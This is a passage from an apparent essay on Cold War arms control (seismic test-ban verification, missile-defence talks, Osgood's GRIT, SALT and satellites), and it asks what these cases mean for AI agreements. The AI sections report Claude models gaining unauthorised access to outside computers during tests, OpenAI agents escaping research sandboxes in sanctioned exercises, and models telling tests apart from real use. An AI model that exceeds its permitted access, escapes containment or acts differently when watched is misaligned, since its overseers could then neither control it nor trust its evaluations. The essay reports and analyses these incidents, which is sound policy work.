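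Half a unit of magnitude greatly changed the workload of a control system, because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year produced a stronger signal than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised this estimate to 25,000, while the Soviet delegation lowered it to 7,400 and then, in its final report, to 3,000.

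The Soviet scientists also rejected the American readings because the seismographs did not exactly match the type recommended in 1958. The Americans replied that no existing instrument did. The two sides also disagreed about a new theory from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its scientists had calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, might then escape detection. Two physicists defended the theory. Albert Latter opposed a test ban, but Hans Bethe was an outspoken supporter of arms control, and his support gave the theory some credibility because the theory damaged a cause he favoured. One Soviet scientist suggested that a large cavity might even strengthen the signal.

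The meeting ended in December without agreement. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. This fits poorly with Haas's theory, in which members of an epistemic community are supposed to share standards of evidence. Barth does not conclude that the scientists were simply following orders. The American scientists were not instructed to stress disagreement, and he found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough to support more than one reading, and each delegation preferred the reading that suited its government.

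Political talks continued in Geneva until January 1962, and a subcommittee of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee took over the work that March. After the Cuban missile crisis, the governments reached a deal by leaving out underground tests, the part their scientists could not settle. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side could rely mainly on its own equipment to detect violations.

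This solution allowed states to carry out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next 30 years. The US Defense Department increased its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, and seismologists later judged that by the end of the decade they could monitor underground tests to the standard that negotiators had wanted in 1963. Yet a comprehensive test ban did not open for signature until 1996, which suggests that detection was not the main obstacle. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a test ban from the start, and opponents like them could cite the scientific uncertainty as a respectable reason to refuse.

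### The argument against missile defences

The argument over missile defences depended less on measurement, because the main question was whether protecting a country could make it less safe. American scientists reasoned that each superpower deterred the other by being able to retaliate after an attack. If one side built defences, the other would fear that its surviving missiles could no longer get through, and would add missiles, or warheads to each missile. The first side might see this as preparation for an attack and respond, and both would spend more without becoming safer.

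Von Hippel writes in *Arms control physics* that American scientists put this case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also made it to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 16 January 1964. He said both countries could give up building a major system, which he estimated would cost at least $15 to 20 billion. Nazarkin (2021) quotes this conversation from Dobrynin's memoirs and describes the Soviet response as negative. The Soviet Union had already begun building defences around Moscow, and its official position was that defence was moral and offence immoral.

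The Disarmament Study Group gave scientists a place to continue the discussion off the record. Organisers at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had been trying to set it up since 1961. In 1963, with Doty as chairman, they obtained money from the Ford Foundation, and the first joint meeting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, according to the Academy's *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, arranged the Soviet side's cooperation.

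Three years later the argument had still made no visible difference to Soviet policy. When the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it. In talks with British ministers, Kosygin asked whether a country relying on offensive weapons did more for peace than one relying on defensive weapons. He also predicted that if governments saved money on missile defence, they would spend it on offensive systems. That September the Johnson administration announced a limited American missile defence system. TIME's *Green Light for ABM* attributed the decision to the discouraging Soviet response and alarm about China.

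In December 1967 seven Americans from the study group travelled to Moscow. US officials had briefed them beforehand, and most of the Russia specialists consulted thought the best result would be a Soviet decision to enter official talks, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). The American delegation included Doty; Kissinger, who was then a White House consultant; and Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser. The Soviet delegates included a lieutenant general who was deputy chief of the commission in charge of military industry. Others sat at the back without speaking, including a first deputy defence minister, the General Staff officer responsible for disarmament and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*.

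The American record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), shows the scientists using their own country's behaviour as evidence. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, explained that the new American defence would need only a few radars and missiles and was meant to stop a small attack from China. But Soviet defences had made it difficult for the project's American opponents to argue against it. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, said that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences, and admitted that this might be an overreaction. The extra warheads were meant to get past defences, but they could also destroy more targets, so the Soviet Union might see them as preparation for a first strike.

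The Soviet participants had their own objections. Aleksandr Shchukin, the lieutenant general, doubted that a country could abolish offensive weapons and keep its defences, because defensive missiles might also be used for attack. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa said that the Vietnam War divided the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while it continued. The participants spent the second day's discussion on the war.

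The American position had also changed. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian and former adviser to the Soviet foreign ministry, was pleased that the Americans now wanted to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. He said he had heard something very different at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defence. SALT I eventually covered both kinds of weapon, so ideas seem to have passed in both directions.

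In May 1972 the Soviet Union accepted the limits that Kosygin had rejected five years earlier. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. Kissinger, by then national security adviser, told members of Congress that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive. His colleagues had made a similar argument in Moscow. But SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both countries then deployed thousands more, so Kosygin's prediction was partly right.

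### Whether the scientists made the difference

Millionshchikov claimed in a 1972 draft report that several Pugwash proposals were later included in international agreements, including the test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention and both parts of SALT I (quoted in Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). The report shows that a senior Soviet scientist thought the meetings had mattered, but Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee and was describing its achievements to his own academy. Von Hippel also credits him and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to change the Soviet government's mind about missile defence.

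Evangelista attributes this influence to access. Respect for scientists gave some of them a privileged route to Soviet leaders, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he argues that supporters of disarmament considerably influenced Soviet policy on testing and missile defences in the 1980s. After 1989, as the political system opened up, they could promote their ideas more freely but were less able to get them adopted. A centralised government may therefore be hard for outside experts to reach but quick to act once they do.

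The main reason for doubt is that Soviet leaders had heard the argument against missile defences by early 1964 but did not act on it for years. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built up its missile forces and the United States decided to build its own defence. Evangelista himself lists rough equality of forces and the cost of the arms race among the influences on cooperation. Historians at the US State Department add that Soviet leaders delayed arms talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. On this view, leaders listened to the scientists once they had other reasons to want a deal.

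The evidence does not rule this out. Historians still know remarkably little about the impact of groups such as Pugwash (Kraft 2018). In a related debate about the end of the Cold War, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of detailed models of ideas' influence but only a few basic accounts of the economic pressures on Moscow.

Other motives still cannot fully explain the form of the agreement. A Soviet government worried only about cost or American missiles could have asked for limits on offensive weapons and kept its defences, as its official position implied. To accept limits on defence, it had to give up that position, and American scientists and officials had spent years giving reasons to do so. Fear of a better American system might have produced the same change, so the evidence for the scientists' influence is not conclusive. Most likely, they influenced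 what the two governments agreed to limit but had much less influence over when they agreed.

Regular meetings between scientists are, on their own, a weak sign that a treaty is coming. The presence of officials responsible for weapons and disarmament is probably a stronger sign, though they may attend only to watch. The presence of generals at the back of the room in December 1967 showed that the Soviet government wanted to hear the argument, though not that it had been persuaded.

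### AI panels and dialogues

The International AI Safety Report has closer ties to governments than any other effort that brings AI experts together across borders. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the independent experts who write it. An advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts, but the government nominees do not sign the findings as commitments. The United States and China both backed the first full edition, published in January 2025, but the United States did not back the second, published in February 2026. The report summarises research and sets no agreed threshold or test.

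The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash. They bring together senior scientists and policy experts, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who sign statements as individuals. The statements bind no government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. These red lines are more specific than a general warning, but they include no measurements. For example, whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm counts as serious.

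The United Nations has a panel with wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. Two members are American and two are Chinese, but all members serve in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. The panel's task is to assess existing research without prescribing policy, and it does not cover military uses of AI. Agreeing on a method for checking compliance with a limit would fall outside that task.

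All three bodies may help experts in different countries agree on what the dangers are, but none does what the Conference of Experts did in 1958. To match it, the American and Chinese governments would have to appoint experts who agree on a method of detection. Their report would need to state what the method is meant to detect, the smallest violation it would reliably catch, how often it would raise a false alarm, and what inspectors would do about doubtful cases. The subject could be narrow, such as how to detect a training run above a certain size, or how to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. The exchange on testing methods that Bessent expected from the November talks could be a start, but sharing practices is easier than agreeing on one method.

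AI experts also lack the kind of evidence that seismologists had. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty, for instance, could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in AI systems before it happens. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

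A dangerous AI model might appear safe when tested, much as a nuclear explosion in an underground cavity could appear smaller on seismographs. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report warned that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. New evidence would also arrive quickly, because developers release new AI models more often than governments tested bombs underground in the 1950s. In 1958, one series of explosions was enough to reopen an agreement within months. Negotiators could respond as they did in 1963, by limiting only what both sides can already measure, but the most worrying capabilities might then remain outside the agreement.

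Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience transfers easily to China. Contacts between American and Chinese scientists are much more extensive than Soviet-American contacts were, so a meeting of arms control experts is less special. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment opposed it. Disputes over trade, the South China Sea or human rights could interrupt the exchange, as the Vietnam War interrupted the Soviet-American one in 1967.

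## Unilateral restraint before the test ban and the biological weapons ban

Scientists in Geneva and Moscow could tell the other side what their governments feared or might accept, but a government can give stronger evidence of its intentions by restraining itself without a binding promise from its rivals. Such unilateral restraint preceded both the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The three nuclear powers of the 1950s paused testing for almost three years before they had agreed on any ban, and President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons more than two years before states signed the convention.

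### When holding back informs a rival

A rival can learn about a state's intentions from its restraint only if a more hostile state would have been less likely to do the same. The restraint must be visible, since a rival cannot respond if a programme ends in secret. The state must also give up something, such as a weapon, a technical lead or a chance to learn. And it should invite the rival to reciprocate. Otherwise the rival may think that the state has merely run short of money or lost interest, and that a response would bring nothing further.

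The Soviet Union met only some of these requirements when it announced a halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958 and called on the West to follow. Its scientists had just finished a series of tests and needed time to prepare another, while the United States was about to begin one. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping, and American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda. Soviet testing resumed that September.

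A larger step would have been more convincing, but a step large enough to convince a rival may also endanger the state that takes it. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this problem, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

### How GRIT works

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke equally threatening replies. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an academic article about this kind of strategy, opens with a passage that makes a similar point: the superpowers had armed themselves through a long series of separate decisions, not by agreement. Osgood thought that separate decisions could also reverse the process. The rules that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an Oregon magazine, quotes from his book amount to the following procedure:

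1. Choose a small conciliatory step, and give the rival no chance to predict its subject, place or timing.
2. Announce the step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
3. Take the step without waiting for the rival to agree.
4. Continue for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere, and vary the steps among military, scientific, economic, legal and other matters.
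5. Accept more risk in later steps only to the degree that the rival has reciprocated.

Osgood also insisted that initiatives be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence. Each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. His examples in an October 1961 talk to Tocsin, a Harvard student group, included withdrawing from some foreign bases and sharing the American early warning system with the other side, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first. The student report of the talk, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), defines an initiative as a peaceful act that offers the other side "a template for equivalent activities".

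A rival could accept every concession and give nothing back. The last rule limits the damage, since a state takes no greater risks until its rival responds. But a suspicious rival would then see only small steps, which are weak evidence of good intentions because a hostile state could safely take them too. GRIT therefore works best when the rival already has some reason to respond.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

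In August 1958, as the Conference of Experts ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once formal negotiations opened, provided the Soviet Union also stopped. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, just after the talks opened. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain then all stopped testing, though they had signed nothing and could not inspect one another. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first, and Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did.

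The halt covered test explosions but not weapons design or preparations for new tests. In a discussion published in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official collection of American documents, the CIA's Herbert Scoville said that Soviet scientists had obviously pursued design work vigorously since 1958. He estimated that the Soviet Union had been preparing the logistics of its next tests since the spring of 1961. American officials also worried that it had already broken the moratorium in secret, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

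On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the White House had learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels and responded about two hours after it was made. The White House statement, published by The American Presidency Project, accused Moscow of using a crisis it had created as a pretext. The Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after the first three Soviet explosions, but did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

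Neither the moratorium nor its collapse was a reliable sign of when a treaty would come. The moratorium began years before the treaty, and the three governments signed less than two years after it collapsed. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits the collapse with helping, because renewed testing spread fallout and public alarm finally forced governments to negotiate. This fits the treaty's exemption for underground tests, which spread less fallout. But the public did not always oppose testing. The JFK Library cites a Gallup poll from July 1961, before the Soviet tests, in which Americans approved of testing by two to one.

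The National Security Archive (2003) stresses a different pressure, from weapons designers and officials on both sides who wanted to test. In its account, this pressure ended the moratorium and also shaped the treaty. The moratorium may still have helped by keeping the talks going and showing that both superpowers could stop for a time. But it gave neither a reason to stop permanently, and Soviet preparations showed how easily a government could get ready to resume.

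### Kennedy's speech of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. He also said that American, British and Soviet representatives would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. *Izvestia* and *Pravda*, the main Soviet newspapers, printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union did not jam American radio broadcasts of it, according to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance an Important Agenda* (2014).

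Other steps followed quickly. On 11 June the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, a step the United States favoured. On 15 June Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The hotline memorandum and the test ban came within two months of the speech, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of Osgood's theory in his 1967 essay *The Kennedy Experiment*. He argued that one side's gestures had brought matching gestures from the other and reduced tension, much as the theory predicted. In his account, the process stalled that autumn because an election was approaching, West Germany's objections were growing more bitter, and the administration feared that public hopes were rising too fast. He added that Moscow had begun to propose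 its own steps, so Washington risked losing control of the pace.

The episode supports GRIT less clearly than Etzioni's account suggests. The Soviet Union had accepted the hotline in April, so the June memorandum was not a reply to the speech. It had also agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them. The United States had not tested in the atmosphere since November 1962, so its new pledge did not interrupt any tests. Khrushchev, for his part, cared less about bombers than about missiles. Clinton St. Quarterly, though sympathetic to Osgood, concedes that neither side gave up anything that would limit its later choices. The Cuban crisis could have prompted both the gestures and the treaty.

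It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center describes Kennedy as familiar with the book. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Both accounts could be true, but Bundy's makes a deliberate sequence of steps unlikely. The speech probably helped by showing the Soviet leadership and the American public that Kennedy was willing to defend an agreement openly. The evidence that small gestures brought about the treaty is much weaker.

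### Nixon's decisions on biological and chemical weapons

Nixon took a larger step on 25 November 1969. After a review lasting several months, he renounced all methods of biological warfare, restricted American research to defence and ordered officials to plan the disposal of existing weapons. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The United States destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973 and turned part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, over to cancer research.

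Nixon publicly renounced an entire class of weapon. He also endorsed the principles of a draft treaty that Britain had presented a few months earlier, which gave other states a way to reciprocate. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. That August the two superpowers presented identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

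Nixon treated chemical weapons differently in the same announcement. He kept the stockpile, but repeated an earlier American promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first and extended it to incapacitating chemicals. The United States also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, more because the public opposed them and stocks were adequate than as an offer to Moscow, and did not resume until 1987. The 18-year halt did not bring a treaty. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention only in January 1993, after long negotiations over inspection.

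One explanation for the contrast is that states give up weapons they value little. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and Nixon relied on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer germs with nuclear weapons. But American generals wanted chemical weapons in Europe to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. These choices fit Lamberth and Scharre's view that arms control succeeds mostly for less valuable weapons.

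But the two cases also differed in other ways. The United States dismantled its biological weapons programme and supported a specific treaty, while it paused production of chemical weapons and kept its existing stock. Governments also insisted on inspecting chemical plants but accepted a biological weapons ban without inspections. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of restraint from the effects of military value and verification.

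Soviet behaviour is harder to explain by the low military value of biological weapons. In the early 1970s, around the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

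Soviet leaders evidently valued biological weapons highly but could sign the convention because they did not expect to be caught violating it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme better. If so, one of the clearest acts of restraint in the Cold War failed to convince some of the people who mattered most. Neither side could inspect the other's laboratories, and states later failed to add a verification protocol to the convention. Nixon's renunciation was a good sign that a treaty was coming, but it did not indicate whether the Soviet Union would comply.

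### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards for its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work because of incidents.

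After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and smaller runs resumed first while the largest stayed on hold (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026; Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In September a configuration error gave another model limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training again.

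Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced the company's own pause on 31 August, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

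| Firm | Work stopped | Period | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed, without internet access during training |
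| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Announced as temporary |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of next model | November to at least January | Still on hold |

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more flaws. These pauses resemble an airline grounding its aircraft after an accident. They were costly, and OpenAI cited "great cost and delays", but the firms were repairing their own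 systems, and neither used its pause as an offer to a rival.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, comes closer to Osgood's idea. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company first disclosed the delay in October among the risks in its share-offering documents, where it also warned that pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards a law binding every frontier developer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks matters when American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.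 Amodei wants to show other firms that responsible practices are possible. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, interprets this as a nudge for them to call for a larger halt.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The 1958 moratorium had the same weakness, since weapons designers kept working. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This may be a larger sacrifice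 than the delay itself. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported, although index funds also had to buy the stock that afternoon.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone will decide when it is satisfied. The commentator still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Independent evaluators working inside the company could provide better evidence. Anthropic promised them employee-like access, and OpenAI then made the same promise, which is the clearest case so far of one AI firm matching another's step. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s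 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that neither firm has delivered the full access it promised.

OpenAI did not match the pretraining delay. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders publicly proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's measures are easy to withdraw because Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

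### Whether firms can stand in for states

Nixon could order the destruction of American biological weapons because the government owned them. In AI, private companies develop the most capable models, so their restraint can slow the technology even if governments do nothing. But one firm's pause does not restrain its competitors. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, when it offered to slow down only if its rivals did too. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the reasoning is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so any pause should cover leading laboratories in several countries and include verification.

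A rival government also has little reason to read a company's decision as national policy, especially when the president rejects it. On 26 September 2026, the day after Xi left Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Beijing could reasonably conclude that American firms might pause for their own reasons while their government still wanted to win.

Anthropic's message to China is mixed as well. It delayed pretraining partly to make its models harder to steal, and Amodei calls for a slower pace while supporting controls on chip exports to China. Both measures may be justified, but neither is a concession to Beijing. Amodei also rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

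Lifland makes a case closer to Osgood's. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Unlike Anthropic's delay, his plan would involve a visible sacrifice, but a much larger one than Osgood's small first steps. The current administration shows no interest in it.

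Domestic law is a more plausible route from corporate to national restraint. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it might help to regulate domestically before coordinating internationally. A law that slowed every American developer would also be easier for China to observe than one company's schedule. Johnson reports that House Democrats, who won a majority in November, have called AI regulation a top priority. To pass a law, they would still need the Senate's agreement and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

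No government is publicly known to have given up an AI capability that it wanted and could have used. A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it prohibits none of them. The closest parallel to the steps of 1963 began in 2022, when the United States, Britain and France declared that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, and Xi joined Biden in affirming this principle in Lima that November. The sequence followed Osgood's procedure quite closely, but the declarations required these governments to give up almost nothing.

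## Satellites, equal forces and the start of SALT

Like restraint, compliance with a treaty has to be visible to the other side. In 1964 American officials did not believe they could check a limit on Soviet missiles without sending inspectors. In 1972 they signed one that relied mainly on satellites for checking. Over the same period the Soviet Union went from far behind in land-based missiles to level with the United States. These two changes help explain why the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded after a similar proposal had failed. Political events in between misled observers several times.

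### From the 1964 freeze to the 1972 signature

In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union explore a "verified freeze" on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear weapons (Russian Life, 2007). Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare this failed proposal with SALT. The freeze would have held missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately disliked them too, because an inspector who examined the part of a missile that carries the warhead might learn how it was meant to get past defences. The officials concluded that they could not accept such inspections at home and could not trust a freeze without them, so the proposal was less likely to succeed than it appeared in public.

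President Johnson told Soviet leaders in late 1966 that he wanted to limit strategic arms, and in March 1967 announced that Kosygin was willing to begin discussions. No talks followed, and the Glassboro summit that June settled little. Two explanations for the summit don't depend on either leader wanting to limit missiles. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* attributes Kosygin's decision to attend to China's first thermonuclear test, a few days earlier. State Department historians say the leaders met partly to look reasonable after their allies had fought the Six-Day War.

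Johnson and Kosygin reached the breakthrough in private letters. Johnson had suggested announcing talks during the United Nations debate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the U.S. State Department, Kosygin answered on 21 June 1968 that restraint in the arms race was of great importance to the Soviet Union. The next day Johnson proposed a joint announcement on 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June. The public learned of the plan only on 1 July. In an ABC broadcast that day, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, Downs (1968) looked to the Soviet Union's military position for an explanation. He thought the news made the world "a little less nervous" but no less dangerous.

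Seven weeks later, just before the two governments were due to announce a summit and the start of formal talks, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson still hoped for a summit, but Nixon won the presidential election in November. According to FAS (2001), Nixon had his own plans for negotiating with Moscow and made sure Soviet leaders knew it. Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

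The SALT talks soon stalled because the Soviet Union wanted a treaty on missile defences, while the United States also wanted to limit offensive missiles. In Cameron's account, the White House sped up the talks when it needed a foreign policy success. On 20 May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on defences with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

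| Date | Event | What a contemporary might have concluded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | United States proposes a freeze | Limits are negotiable | Soviet Union refuses |
| March 1967 | Johnson announces Soviet willingness to talk | Talks are close | No talks for 32 months |
| September 1967 | United States announces a missile defence system | The arms race is getting worse | Both sides agree to talk within ten months |
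| July 1968 | Joint announcement of talks | Talks are certain | Invasion of Czechoslovakia in seven weeks |
| August 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia | Talks are dead | Talks open 15 months later |
| November 1969 | Talks open | A deal is possible | Signature 30 months later |

Before November 1969, an observer who predicted the near future from each event would have been wrong every time. Satellite coverage and launcher numbers, which changed more slowly, were better guides.

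### Satellites and national technical means

American reconnaissance satellites returned their first photographs in August 1960. Analysts could then find Soviet missile silos, which took many months to build, and count submarines in shipyards and ports. The Soviet Union had long treated such observation as spying, and in 1955 it rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each country photograph the other from aircraft. But in 1963, once it had its own reconnaissance satellites, it stopped asking the United Nations to ban them. This was an early public sign that both superpowers might tolerate being watched from space.

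SALT I made this tolerance a rule. Each side would check compliance with its own national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). In Washington, a Verification Panel under Kissinger studied what American intelligence could detect. Eric Edelman, writing for CSBA, an American defence research institute, credits national technical means with getting around Soviet objections to inspectors, though American doubts about Soviet compliance persisted.

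Satellites also influenced what the two sides limited. Coe and Vaynman note that American satellites could reliably photograph launchers but not missiles. The freeze would have limited missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. A photograph of a silo didn't show how many warheads its missile carried or how many spare missiles were in storage.

Satellites had been returning photographs for more than three years when the United States proposed the freeze, which complicates the claim that they made SALT I possible. Coe and Vaynman answer that later improvements gave American officials more confidence in satellites. But the freeze also covered the characteristics of weapons, which are hard to judge from orbit. So SALT I was easier to verify both because satellites had improved and because its terms were easier to check from orbit.

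The public had only a partial view of this precursor. Johnson told an audience in March 1967 that space photography had shown how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the US government did not officially acknowledge its reconnaissance satellites until 1978. An official with access to the photographs could have realized much earlier than a journalist that limits on launchers could now be verified.

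### How the Soviet Union caught up

The table gives Western estimates of land-based intercontinental missile launchers in the middle of each year. Published figures vary, especially for the Soviet Union.

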